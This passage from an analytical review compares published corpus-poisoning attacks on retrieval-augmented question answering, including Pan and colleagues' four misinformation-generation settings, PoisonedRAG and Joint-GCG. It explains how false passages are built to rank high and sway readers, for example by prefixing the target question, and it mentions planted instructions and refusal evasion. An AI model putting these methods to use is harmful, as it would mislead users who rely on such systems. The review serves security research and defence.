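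Pan and colleagues also generated one fake document per question in each setting. They used 1,500 questions from Natural Questions and 1,534 about COVID-19 news, and built a separate polluted corpus for each setting. The system divided the documents into 100-word passages, so longer documents produced more passages. Natural Questions yielded about 4,100 passages for GenRead (an average of 2.7 per question), 3,000 for Reit, 2,300 for Revise and 1,700 for CtrlGen (1.1 per question). On the COVID-19 questions, CtrlGen averaged 2.5 passages per question, and Revise had the lowest average at 1.8.

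These differences can matter when only 10 passages reach the reader. A document split into three passages has three chances of being retrieved. The settings therefore differ in the amount of false text as well as in how it is written.

Pan and colleagues inserted every document into the corpus themselves, so they too assumed that an attacker has access to the corpus, without testing it. They cite reasons to expect misinformation to reach the pages a system collects. For example, attackers can take over expired web domains that a corpus still links to.

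### What the passages cost in 2023

At the 2023 estimate of one to four cents per document, generating one document for each of the 1,500 Natural Questions items would have cost $15 to $60. Pan and colleagues also note that text-davinci-003 cost about ten times as much as the model behind ChatGPT at the time, so an attacker could have paid much less.

The estimate leaves out the cost of getting a page into the corpus. A web domain, an established Wikipedia account or access to a company's files could easily cost more than generating the text. Cheap generation mainly helps an attacker who has many target questions and already has somewhere to publish.

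### Distinctions that the four settings merge

*Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) classifies generated misinformation by type (such as rumour or clickbait), domain, source, intent and error, without reference to retrieval. "Source" means how someone obtains the text from the model, and covers seven methods in three groups: hallucination, arbitrary generation and controllable generation.

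Chen and Shu tried each method 100 times on ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo). Their "attacking success rate" is the share of attempts that the model did not refuse, and the test did not involve a question-answering system. The last column gives Pan and colleagues' setting closest to each method.

| Method | What the user supplies | Not refused | Closest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated news | A request for news | 100% | GenRead |
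| Totally arbitrary | A request for misinformation | 5% | None |
| Partially arbitrary | The same, with a domain and type | 9% | None |
| Paraphrase | A misleading passage | 100% | Reit, loosely |
| Rewriting | A misleading passage and a more convincing style | 100% | None |
| Open-ended | A misleading sentence | 100% | CtrlGen |
| Information manipulation | A factual passage and a kind of error | 87% | Revise |

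Chen and Shu suggest that ChatGPT refused the arbitrary requests because they contained words such as "misinformation". The information manipulation prompt also used that word but usually succeeded. Pan and colleagues' instructions ask for support for an "opinion" or for a rephrased response, which sounds like ordinary writing help, so refusals probably wouldn't have been much of an obstacle in 2023. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), reports that people can still get fake news from models with safeguards by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around those safeguards.

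The two classifications differ most in how they treat existing misinformation. In Chen and Shu's paraphrasing and rewriting settings, the attacker already has a false passage and wants to hide its authorship or make it more persuasive. Pan and colleagues have no setting for this, although it may be common in practice because someone running a disinformation campaign is likely to have material already. Their Reit setting resembles paraphrasing, but it expands a short answer into many sentences instead of restating an existing passage.

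Chen and Shu also separate kinds of error that Pan and colleagues treat alike. In CtrlGen, Revise and Reit, the planted error is always a wrong short answer. Chen and Shu's list includes outdated information, ambiguous descriptions, incomplete facts and false context. An old article with a figure that was once correct could mislead a system even if nothing in it was invented. A passage that leaves out an important condition might also mislead it, and comparing the passage with reference answers might not reveal the problem.

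*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) adds genre to Chen and Shu's error types, so a false claim can appear as a blog, a news report, a science reference or an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Pan and colleagues' settings vary form and content together. CtrlGen produces an article and Reit produces a list, so a difference between their results could come from the format, the number of repetitions or both. Reit's main contribution is to separate text written for machines from text written for people, a distinction that neither Chen and Shu's scheme nor the 2025 one makes.

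Security surveys from 2026 sort attacks by what they target. Wei and colleagues distinguish attacks on content, on the social setting in which it spreads, and on the evidence that verification systems use. They place Pan and colleagues' work under content and corpus poisoning under evidence. This split is useful because the four settings describe only how the attacker writes a passage, and getting it into the corpus is a separate capability. The same CtrlGen document could come from an attacker with a personal blog or one with write access to a company's files.

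Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on a fixed set of known questions from attacks with a broader aim, such as changing the answers to future questions about a person or topic. By that definition, all three deliberate settings belong to the first group. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 31 belong to the second group, although that count also includes attacks that extract private data from the corpus.

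## How much damage did each way of generating do, and why?

Reit, the setting that restates a false answer for machines, did the most damage in every system that Pan and colleagues tested. The ranking of the other three settings changed with the corpus, retriever and reader.

### The 2023 results

The two question sets are NQ-1500, which comes from Natural Questions, and CovidNews, which comes from StreamingQA, a dataset based on news articles. NQ-1500 has a corpus of about 21 million Wikipedia passages, and CovidNews has one of 3.3 million news passages. False passages made up at most 0.02 percent of the Wikipedia corpus and about 0.1 percent of the news corpus.

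Pan and colleagues combined two retrievers, BM25 and the dense retriever DPR (Karpukhin et al.), with two readers. The readers were FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder), which was trained on Natural Questions and takes in 100 passages at once, and text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5 below), which received 10. The table gives exact match in percent.

| Questions | Retriever and reader | Clean | GenRead | CtrlGen | Revise | Reit |
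|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-1500 | DPR, FiD | 49.73 | 47.40 | 42.27 | 42.80 | 30.53 |
| NQ-1500 | BM25, FiD | 41.20 | 39.27 | 32.87 | 32.40 | 14.60 |
| NQ-1500 | DPR, GPT-3.5 | 37.13 | 35.07 | 30.07 | 27.33 | 23.67 |
| NQ-1500 | BM25, GPT-3.5 | 28.20 | 28.33 | 22.60 | 19.20 | 3.53 |
| CovidNews | DPR, FiD | 23.60 | 20.14 | 15.65 | 19.30 | 11.73 |
| CovidNews | BM25, FiD | 29.01 | 18.93 | 13.47 | 23.13 | 9.07 |
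| CovidNews | DPR, GPT-3.5 | 20.47 | 16.75 | 13.75 | 15.38 | 9.32 |
| CovidNews | BM25, GPT-3.5 | 32.59 | 19.80 | 13.40 | 24.67 | 8.60 |

The largest loss was for BM25 with GPT-3.5 on NQ-1500, where Reit lowered exact match from 28.20 to 3.53 percent, a relative loss of 87 percent.

CtrlGen did more damage than Revise in all four systems on CovidNews. On NQ-1500, Revise did clearly more damage when GPT-3.5 was the reader, but with FiD the two settings differed by only seven or eight questions, too few to rank them.

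GenRead lowered accuracy by at most 6 percent on NQ-1500 but by 15 to 39 percent on CovidNews. In the two BM25 systems on CovidNews, GenRead's accidental errors did more damage than Revise, a deliberate attack.

### How often the retrievers returned a false passage

Pan and colleagues measured retrieval with PQ@k (PQ for "poisoned questions"), the share of questions with at least one generated passage among the top k. PQ@10 is the relevant figure for GPT-3.5 and PQ@100 for FiD. The table gives both in percent, with PQ@10 first.

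| Setting | NQ-1500, DPR | NQ-1500, BM25 | CovidNews, DPR | CovidNews, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenRead | 63.1 / 92.7 | 57.9 / 83.0 | 25.5 / 49.2 | 49.3 / 65.3 |
| CtrlGen | 49.7 / 82.3 | 29.4 / 54.6 | 18.6 / 39.5 | 75.6 / 86.6 |
| Revise | 67.1 / 91.9 | 72.5 / 93.5 | 40.4 / 71.5 | 60.7 / 82.8 |
| Reit | 48.9 / 77.3 | 96.8 / 99.0 | 54.7 / 76.5 | 94.4 / 97.8 |

BM25 returned a Reit passage in the top ten for almost every question. A 100-word Reit passage can repeat the question's words about five times. With k₁ at 0.9 and a passage of average length, using a word five times instead of once raises its contribution from 53 to 85 percent of its full weight. A genuine passage may mention the subject once and omit some of the question's other words.

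On NQ-1500, DPR returned Reit passages for only about half of the questions, fewer than for any other setting. Reit passages are numbered lists of near-identical sentences, which look little like the Wikipedia passages DPR was trained on, and this may have lowered their scores. On CovidNews, however, DPR returned Reit passages more often than passages from any other setting.

Other dense retrievers also give higher scores for repetition and exact wording. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared scores for pairs of passages built to differ in one respect, using 250 questions per test. Passages tended to score higher if they were shorter, repeated the subject's name, spelled it exactly as the question did, or put the relevant sentence first. The paper then compared a passage that combined these features but lacked the answer with one that contained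 the answer among unrelated sentences. Even the best retrievers gave the passage with the answer the higher score less than 10 percent of the time. For a question about the publisher of the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a passage that repeated the title scored higher than one that named Ubisoft. A Reit passage shares several of these features, since it repeats the subject's name and gives the false answer in its first sentence.

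Revise was effective with both retrievers on NQ-1500. Pan and colleagues say this is because it starts from a real passage that was already relevant to the question.

### How often a retrieved passage changed the answer

Retrieval alone doesn't explain the damage. With DPR and GPT-3.5 on NQ-1500, Reit lowered accuracy the most, by 36 percent, even though the fewest questions (49 percent) had a Reit passage in the top ten. Revise had a passage in the top ten for 67 percent of questions and lowered accuracy by 26 percent. The corresponding figures were 50 and 19 percent for CtrlGen, and 63 and 6 percent for GenRead.

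Dividing the relative loss by PQ@10 gives a rough loss per poisoned question. For Reit in this system, the relative loss is (37.13 − 23.67) / 37.13, or 36.3 percent, and dividing by 48.93 percent gives 0.74. If false passages turned up equally often for questions the system could and couldn't answer, it lost 74 percent of its correct answers on poisoned questions. The table gives the same calculation for each system with GPT-3.5 as the reader.

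| Setting | NQ-1500, DPR | NQ-1500, BM25 | CovidNews, DPR | CovidNews, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenRead | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| CtrlGen | 0.38 | 0.68 | 1.76 | 0.78 |
| Revise | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Reit | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

In the first column, CtrlGen and Revise have almost equal ratios. Revise did more damage in that system mainly because DPR returned its passages more often. Reit's ratio is nearly twice as high, so its passages changed more answers once they reached the reader model.

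In the last column, GenRead, CtrlGen and Reit are all close to 0.8. Reit's lead over CtrlGen in that system came from retrieval, since BM25 returned Reit's passages for 94 percent of questions and CtrlGen's for 76 percent.

The value of 1.76 shows that the ratio is crude, because a system can't lose more correct answers than it had. With DPR on CovidNews, CtrlGen lowered exact match by 6.72 points, although only 18.64 percent of questions had a false passage in the top ten. If the whole loss came from those questions, the system must have answered at least 36 percent of them correctly before the pollution, compared with 20 percent of all questions. DPR was therefore probably returning false passages mostly for questions the system could already answer.

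The ratio also doesn't distinguish a question with one false passage in the top ten from a question with several. It doesn't reflect how high the false passages ranked or whether they displaced genuine evidence. PQ@k even counts a passage generated for a different question.

### Why repetition may sway a reader

Pan and colleagues suggest that Reit works by flooding the reader with apparent evidence, which distracts it from authentic passages. They didn't test repetition separately, but later experiments have.

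In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables with conflicting values for a fictional person, place or organisation. One table cited a government agency and the other a social media account. Most models favoured the government's value. When the researchers showed the social media table twice, under the same account name, all 13 switched to its value, and the average preference moved by 30 points. When they instead named two accounts above a single table, the average moved by only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's value. Repeating the text therefore mattered much more than adding a source. Telling the models to ignore repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore their original preferences.

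This only partly supports the 2023 explanation. Schuster and colleagues repeated identical tables and made the models choose between two answers, whereas Reit rephrases a claim within a passage and the reader writes its own answer. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) offers some evidence about the 2023 reader itself, text-davinci-003, which rated repeated statements as truer in an earlier experiment by Griffin and colleagues. In the paper's own simulations, the effect of repetition depended on the model.

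### The amount of false text

Pan and colleagues don't explain why CtrlGen overtook Revise on CovidNews. One likely reason is that CtrlGen supplied more passages than Revise on CovidNews (3,900 compared with 2,700), so it could fill more of the top ten places. On NQ-1500, it had supplied fewer.

The real articles that Revise starts from may also have been less suitable. Revise keeps most of the original article, so the result depends on how closely that article addresses the question. In the Fauci example, the article was about a vaccine trial rather than his hopes. A CtrlGen passage, by contrast, addresses the question from its first sentence. This difference would fit the ratios for BM25 on CovidNews, which are 0.78 for CtrlGen and 0.40 for Revise.

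The overall ranking is also less certain because the settings supplied different amounts of text. Among the deliberate settings on NQ-1500, Reit supplied the most passages, followed by Revise and then CtrlGen, and they rank in the same order by damage in three of the four systems. Some of the apparent effect of how the passages were written could therefore come from how many there were.

Volume can't fully explain the differences in damage, though. GenRead supplied the most passages on NQ-1500 and did the least damage. On CovidNews, Reit supplied 3,300 passages, fewer than CtrlGen, but did more damage in all four systems. A fairer comparison would plant the same number of equally long passages for each question in every setting.

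### What exact match leaves out

The exact match scores don't show how often the systems gave the planted answer, and that rate could be higher than the fall in exact match. With BM25 and GPT-3.5 on NQ-1500, Reit lowered exact match by 24.67 points. But the system was wrong on 71.80 percent of questions before the pollution, and it may have switched to the planted answer on many of those without changing the score.

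GenRead has a different problem, because many of its passages are true. With BM25 and GPT-3.5 on NQ-1500, exact match rose by 0.13 points, or about two questions, after the pollution. Correct passages probably helped on some questions while hallucinations did harm on others, and the score shows only the net effect. GenRead's low ratios on NQ-1500 are therefore not evidence that readers resist hallucinations. Testing that would require separating the true GenRead passages from the false ones.

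Pan and colleagues attribute GenRead's greater damage on CovidNews to gaps in what GPT-3.5 had learned, possibly because its training relied heavily on Wikipedia. These gaps would have led the model to make more errors about pandemic news than about encyclopedia subjects.

### Comparisons on newer readers

Later studies often use a single style of false passage. *MIRAGE* (2026) makes small edits to retrieved passages, much as Revise does. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) has a model write a confident explanation that contradicts the correct answer, which is closer to CtrlGen.

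*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of generating false documents on six readers, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Each question asked whether a treatment works; 22 were about COVID-19 and 27 about other health subjects, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. The researchers gave each document directly to the reader, so the experiment measures only the document's effect on the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the medical consensus when the question was neutrally worded.

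| Document given to the reader | Closest 2023 setting | COVID-19: GPT-4.1 | COVID-19: GPT-5 | Other health: GPT-4.1 | Other health: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 86.3 | 86.3 | 88.9 | 81.6 |
| Genuine helpful page | None | 95.3 | 94.8 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| Paraphrase of a harmful page | None | 83.4 | 85.5 | 62.9 | 57.7 |
| Helpful page with its facts inverted | Revise | 78.8 | 82.9 | 34.5 | 37.1 |
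| False article written from scratch | CtrlGen | 19.2 | 31.1 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

A false article written from scratch did far more damage than an altered page, and the other four readers showed the same pattern. CtrlGen also did more damage than Revise on CovidNews, but the gap there was much smaller. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that a model writing from scratch can be more fluent and confident because no existing text constrains it. An altered page may also keep enough of the original to weaken its false claim.

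The documents came from *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025), which measured the share of genuine helpful pages that a false document outranked. Articles written from scratch outranked up to 99.2 percent of these pages, pages with inverted facts 59 to 72 percent, and rewritten or paraphrased harmful pages often less than 50 percent. On these health questions, writing from scratch was therefore better for both retrieval and persuasion. On NQ-1500, by contrast, both retrievers had returned Revise passages more often than CtrlGen ones. The type of question may explain the difference, since an article about whether a treatment works can repeat the question almost word for word and then answer it.

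Some documents may also have done little damage because they never made the intended claim. In a check with GPT-4o, nearly all the articles that GPT-4o had written from scratch took the false position. When a DeepSeek model wrote the articles instead, only 35.2 percent of those about COVID-19 took it. A ranking of generation methods may therefore not hold for a different writer model.

None of the six methods corresponds to Reit or GenRead. It remains unclear whether restating a claim would still do more damage than writing a full article when the reader is a model such as GPT-5.

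### Thin evidence

Pan and colleagues conclude that questions without dependable evidence are easier to manipulate. To compare their two corpora, they used DPR to retrieve 100 passages for each question and checked them for correct answers. At least one passage contained a correct answer for 82.7 percent of the NQ-1500 questions but only 57.8 percent of the CovidNews questions (Recall@100). Correct answers appeared an average of 12 times in the CovidNews passages and 17 times in the NQ-1500 passages. The first passage containing one ranked 18th on average for CovidNews and 8th for NQ-1500. GPT-3.5 received only the top ten passages, so it would often have had no genuine evidence to set against a false one.

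The exact match scores mostly fit this account. In 12 of the 16 combinations of system and setting, the relative loss was larger on CovidNews than on NQ-1500. Three of the four exceptions involve Revise. But CtrlGen also supplied more than twice as many passages on CovidNews, so its greater effect there can't be attributed to thin evidence alone.

Low recall may also mean that DPR failed to find some genuine passages, not that the corpus lacked them. DPR had been trained on Natural Questions and similar datasets, and BM25 gave better results on the clean news corpus with either reader model. The reader model misses the evidence in both cases, but the operator could fix a weak retriever more easily than a lack of reliable reporting.

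*SilentRetrieval* (2026) planted one false document for each of 3,452 Natural Questions items and varied the corpus size to change how many other documents competed with the planted ones. As the corpus grew, the retriever returned the planted documents less often, and the attack success rate fell overall.

The subject of a false document can affect how much damage it does, even when the model is given no competing evidence. In the experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, false documents about COVID-19 misled models less often than those about other health subjects. The researchers suggest that developers had put more effort into training models against COVID-19 misinformation than against false claims such as duct tape being a treatment for warts. Being able to answer correctly without a document wasn't enough protection. GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both sets without a document, but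 after it was given one false article, 19.2 percent of its COVID-19 answers and 4.4 percent of its other answers matched the consensus.

### Why reading more passages did not help

Pan and colleagues tested whether giving the reader more passages would dilute the false ones. The relative loss, measured against the clean score for the same number of passages, hardly changed and in some cases grew. They point to the earlier finding in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* that readers rely on a few highly relevant passages however many they receive.

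Another reason may be that a longer list brings in false passages that had ranked too low before, along with genuine ones. With DPR on NQ-1500, a CtrlGen passage appeared in the top ten for 50 percent of questions and in the top 100 for 82 percent. The extra genuine passages also rank lower and are less likely to contain the answer.

By contrast, adding passages known to be reliable can reduce the damage. Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a false article written from scratch about a general health question, with the question worded to favour the truth. Only 1.7 percent of its answers agreed with the consensus. Adding one genuine helpful page raised agreement to 39.1 percent when that page came first and 45.0 percent when it came second. Agreement was often 100 percent with eight helpful excerpts and two false ones, but 4.35 percent with two helpful excerpts and eight false ones.

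An operator usually can't choose that mixture by hand. When a standard ranking model picked the ten best excerpts from all the documents, 92 to 94 percent of its picks were generated falsehoods. GPT-4.1 then agreed with the consensus on 24.9 percent of the neutrally worded COVID-19 questions and 13.0 percent of the others. Generated falsehoods made up more than three-quarters of that collection, a far larger share than in the 2023 corpora, but the ranking model still picked them more often than random selection would have.

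## How much does knowing the retriever help an attacker?

None of the four generation settings uses technical knowledge of the system under attack. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters could use them to tune a passage to rank higher. In the best-known test, having the parameters made almost no difference to the attack's success on average, because the attacker already knew the exact question.

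In PoisonedRAG, released in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Zou and colleagues ran the attack with and without the retriever's parameters. Averaged over three datasets and eight reader models, the success rate was 94.0 percent with the parameters and 93.9 percent without them.

### The attacker's problem in formal terms

In both versions, the attacker can't see the corpus or access the reader. The attacker has the retriever's parameters only in the white-box version.

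Zou and colleagues give two reasons for studying the white-box version. Some products use a retriever that anyone can download, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. They also cite Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

The attacker's objective is to find the set of poisoned passages Γ that gives the highest attack success rate. A constraint fixes what the reader receives for each target question Qᵢ:

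E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) = the k passages in D ∪ Γ that the retriever scores highest for Qᵢ

D is the clean corpus, D ∪ Γ is the corpus after poisoning, and E is the set of retrieved passages.

This attacker can't solve the problem directly because they see neither the corpus nor the reader. Even with the reader's parameters, solving it could take a lot of compute, and the resulting text might not work on other readers. Zou and colleagues therefore derive two conditions for each passage. The retrieval condition, which comes from the constraint, is that the passage must be among the top k for its target question. The generation condition, which comes from the objective, is that the reader should give the target answer when this passage is its only evidence. *ToxicRAG* builds its one-document attack on the same two conditions.

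Zou and colleagues call both the retrieval and generation conditions necessary. The retrieval condition clearly is, but the generation condition is closer to a rule of thumb. Several passages might mislead the model together even if none does so alone, and a passage that works alone may fail when genuine evidence is also retrieved. In their technical report, the black-box attack succeeded on 48 percent of Natural Questions (NQ) items when one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned, 76 percent with two, 84 percent with three, 90 percent with four and 100 percent with five.

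### Why the two conditions can conflict

A persuasive passage containing the false answer may not resemble the question enough to rank high, while a copy of the question matches it very closely but contains no answer.

An earlier experiment shows how large this conflict can be. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, used a retriever's parameters to change a passage word by word until it scored high for many questions. With the retriever Contriever, one such passage reached the top 20 for 84.2 percent of NQ test questions. When the passage had to begin with a fixed conspiracy claim about chemtrails, the rate fell to 11.7 percent. With ten passages, the same requirement lowered the rate from 98.1 to 59.6 percent.

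PoisonedRAG avoids much of the conflict between these goals by building each passage from two parts, P = S ⊕ I. The opening, S, gets the passage retrieved, and the body, I, makes the false claim. A writer model first produces a body of about 30 words. The attacker then gives it to their own language model as the only evidence, and generates a new body if the model doesn't return the target answer. This took an average of 1.2 to 2.7 queries, depending on the dataset. For the question about who runs OpenAI, the body said that Tim Cook became its chief executive in 2024.

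In the black-box version, the opening is the target question itself. It makes the passage resemble the question and doesn't interfere with the claim. In the white-box version, the attacker starts from the question and alters its words to solve

S = argmax over S′ of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

Here f_Q and f_T are the retriever's question and passage networks, and Sim is its relevance score. This search took about 26 seconds per passage, while adding the question took almost no time.

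### What the retriever's parameters added

Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three datasets, including HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and MS-MARCO, which has real Bing queries with passages from the web. The attacker planted five passages per question, the same number that the system retrieved. The default system, which used Contriever as the retriever and Google's PaLM 2 as the reader, answered 70 to 83 percent of questions correctly before the poisoning.

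The table gives attack success rates in percent. The averages are calculated from the published results for the eight readers.

| Dataset | PaLM 2, black-box | PaLM 2, white-box | Eight readers, black-box | Eight readers, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 97 | 97 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| HotpotQA | 99 | 94 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| MS-MARCO | 91 | 90 | 91.1 | 89.3 |

The white-box version was more effective in 11 of the 24 combinations of dataset and reader, less effective in 10 and equally effective in 3, although Zou and colleagues write that it was more effective in most cases.

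The white-box attack had little room to improve retrieval, because the black-box passages already took up most of the top five places. With five passages planted and five retrieved, retrieval F1 equals the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned. The black-box share was 96 percent on NQ, 100 percent on HotpotQA and 89 percent on MS-MARCO. The white-box version raised it to 100 percent on NQ and 94 percent on MS-MARCO.

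Zou and colleagues suspect two reasons why the white-box version sometimes did worse. Changing words to raise the similarity score may slightly damage the passage's meaning, and an intact question at the start may make the reader model more likely to use the claim as its answer.

Their appendix offers some support for this explanation by comparing the versions with the same number of poisoned passages in the top five. With one poisoned passage, the black-box version succeeded on 48 percent of NQ questions and the white-box version on 40 percent. On MS-MARCO, the black-box version did better at every number from one to five. HotpotQA fits the explanation less well, since the white-box version did better there with two, three or four.

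Another appendix result suggests that the two versions differed in more than their openings. On HotpotQA, the black-box bodies alone succeeded on 100 percent of questions and the white-box bodies on 71 percent, although the retriever returned nearly all of both. The white-box search, as described, changes only the opening, so the bodies should have worked equally well. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is harder to attribute the gaps between the versions to knowledge of the retriever.

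### Where access to the retriever did help

Among the tests with different retrievers, knowing the retriever's parameters helped the attacker most clearly on MS-MARCO with Contriever-ms, a version of Contriever fine-tuned on that dataset. The attack's success rate rose from 83 percent without the parameters to 93 percent with them, and the poisoned share of the top five retrieved texts rose from 91 to 99 percent. With another retriever, ANCE, the success rate was 87 percent either way.

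Some readers also gave the target answer more often in the white-box version. On NQ, the rate rose from 92 to 99 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 88 to 96 percent for Vicuna-7B. But on MS-MARCO, it fell from 91 to 74 percent for LLaMA-2-13B. Each percentage point represents one question, so the smallest differences mean little.

Knowing the retriever's parameters didn't help the attacker much more when the corpus was larger. When Zou and colleagues used 21 million Wikipedia passages instead of 2.7 million, the attack's success rate on NQ questions was 95 percent without the parameters and 97 percent with them.

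The scoring method also affects these comparisons. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the response. They therefore counted a response in which GPT-4 named John Williams as the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then gave the real composer. When people judged the NQ answers, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97 to 92 percent for the black-box version and from 99 to 93 percent for the white-box version. For GPT-3.5, the gap between the versions grew from 7 to 11 percentage points.

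Access to the retriever can't fix every failed attack. In one case, the poisoned passage credited John Newton with the carol "What Child Is This?", but a genuine passage named William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 answered with Dix. In another, the poisoned passage contained the correct answer. It said that an ion "typically known as the acetate ion" was now called the sulfate ion, and GPT-3.5 answered with acetate. Tuning the poisoned text more closely to the retriever might have displaced the genuine carol passage, but fixing the ion passage would have required rewriting its body.

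### What happens when an attack meets only one condition

Zou and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with five other attacks, most of which meet only one of the conditions. Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate, followed by the share of the five retrieved passages that were poisoned, both in percent.

| Planted text | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3 / 100 | 6 / 100 | 2 / 100 |
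| Random-looking text tuned for retrieval | 1 / 99 | 1 / 100 | 3 / 97 |
| Random-looking text tuned for the answer | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Plain disinformation | 69 / 48 | 100 / 99 | 57 / 36 |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 62 / 73 | 93 / 99 | 71 / 75 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 97 / 96 | 99 / 100 | 91 / 89 |

The first two rows show that filling the top five results isn't enough to control the answer. The retriever returned the attack texts almost every time, but they contained no false claim for the reader to repeat. Zhong and colleagues designed the method in the second row to get passages retrieved, not to produce a chosen answer.

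The third row is less informative because PaLM 2 never read the attack text. Zou and colleagues tuned strings of characters on Vicuna-7B until that model gave the false answer, but the retriever never returned those strings. The result confirms that retrieval matters but doesn't test whether text tuned on one model would mislead another.

The disinformation baseline is the body of a PoisonedRAG passage without the opening. It closely resembles CtrlGen, since both attacks give the writer model the question and a false answer, and Zou and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues' paper as a source for the baseline. But the baseline attacker plants five short texts instead of one longer document, and checks each against a language model first. Pan and colleagues also measured success differently. The baseline's 69 percent success rate therefore can't be used as an estimate for CtrlGen.

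Adding the question to the front of the disinformation raised the success rate by 28 points on NQ and 34 on MS-MARCO. On HotpotQA, disinformation succeeded on every question even without the question added, probably because HotpotQA questions combine facts from different articles. A genuine passage usually covers only part of such a question, while a false passage written to answer it can cover all of it.

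HotpotQA also gives the fairest comparison between false claims and planted instructions, because the retriever returned 99 percent of both. False claims succeeded on 100 percent of questions and instructions on 93 percent. On NQ, the instructions took more of the top five places but succeeded less often. On MS-MARCO, the instructions succeeded more often, probably because the retriever returned about twice as many of them as of the false claims. These instructions contained the target question, which gave them an advantage in retrieval over plain disinformation.

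### Knowing the question can replace knowing the retriever

PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker still knows the exact wording of the target question, so Xu and colleagues place PoisonedRAG among the attacks on known questions.

Zhong and colleagues studied an attacker with nearly the opposite knowledge, who has the retriever's parameters and a sample of typical questions but doesn't know which questions users will ask. The researchers optimised the planted passages on training questions and tested them on others. The table shows the percentage of NQ test questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

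| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on NQ | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

Contriever, which was trained without labelled question-passage pairs, was by far the easiest retriever to attack. The others required many more planted passages, but 500 were enough to affect at least half of the questions for every single-vector dense retriever tested. The same 500 were used for the whole test set, whereas PoisonedRAG plants five for each question.

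The optimised passages also worked on subjects they had not been optimised for. Fifty passages optimised for Contriever on NQ reached the top 20 for 94.1 percent of questions in a finance collection. But the passages hardly worked on other retrievers. When Zhong and colleagues tested passages optimised for one model on a similar one, such as Contriever and Contriever-ms, success was below 0.5 percent, and they found no transfer between different families. None of the passages optimised for Contriever reached the top 20 under BM25. An attempt to optimise passages for BM25 directly also failed, producing texts such as the word "what" repeated 50 times.

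An attacker who must cover unseen questions with optimised text depends heavily on knowing the retriever's parameters. Having the exact target question largely removes this need, because a passage that opens with the question scores high on many retrievers. PoisonedRAG's black-box attack uses such passages, and its success rates ranged from 83 to 100 percent across Contriever, Contriever-ms and ANCE on the three datasets.

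### What access to the reader adds

Access to the reader matters more when the attacker plants only one passage, which has to compete with genuine evidence.

In *Joint-GCG*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who has the parameters of both the retriever and the reader. The attacker plants one passage per question and can see the genuine passages that the system retrieves. The researchers added a short string to each of Zou and colleagues' black-box passages, optimised to give both the poisoned passage a high rank and the target answer a high probability.

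On NQ with Contriever as the retriever, optimisation raised the attack's success rate from 50 to 92 percent with Llama3-8B as the reader and from 34 to 95 percent with Qwen2-7B. The starting rates are much lower than in the main PoisonedRAG experiments because each question had one poisoned passage instead of five.

Much of the gain seems to come from influencing the reader. On MS-MARCO with Contriever, the untuned passages reached the top five for 98 percent of questions, but only about half the attacks succeeded. But an attacker who tunes for the reader still needs to consider retrieval. When Wang and colleagues optimised for Llama3 alone on NQ, the passage reached the top five for 72 percent of questions, compared with 99 percent when they optimised for both Llama3 and the retriever.

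This attacker also depends on seeing the competing evidence. Wang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because many systems cite their sources. But the attacker would have to query the system to see those sources, which PoisonedRAG's attacker can't do. To test an attacker without this access, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write substitute passages for each question and optimised against those. The table gives success rates on MS-MARCO in percent.

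| Retriever and reader | Before optimisation | Optimised with genuine passages | Optimised with substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama3-8B | 51 | 94.0 | 62.0 |
| Contriever, Qwen2-7B | 49 | 96.3 | 58.0 |
| BGE, Llama3-8B | 31 | 87.0 | 41.0 |
| BGE, Qwen2-7B | 27 | 92.0 | 36.7 |

With substitutes, the attacker lost about three-quarters or more of the gain in every row, despite still having the parameters of both models. The attacker also had some help, since the prompt that produced the substitutes included the correct answer. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe these results as evidence that the attack is practical.

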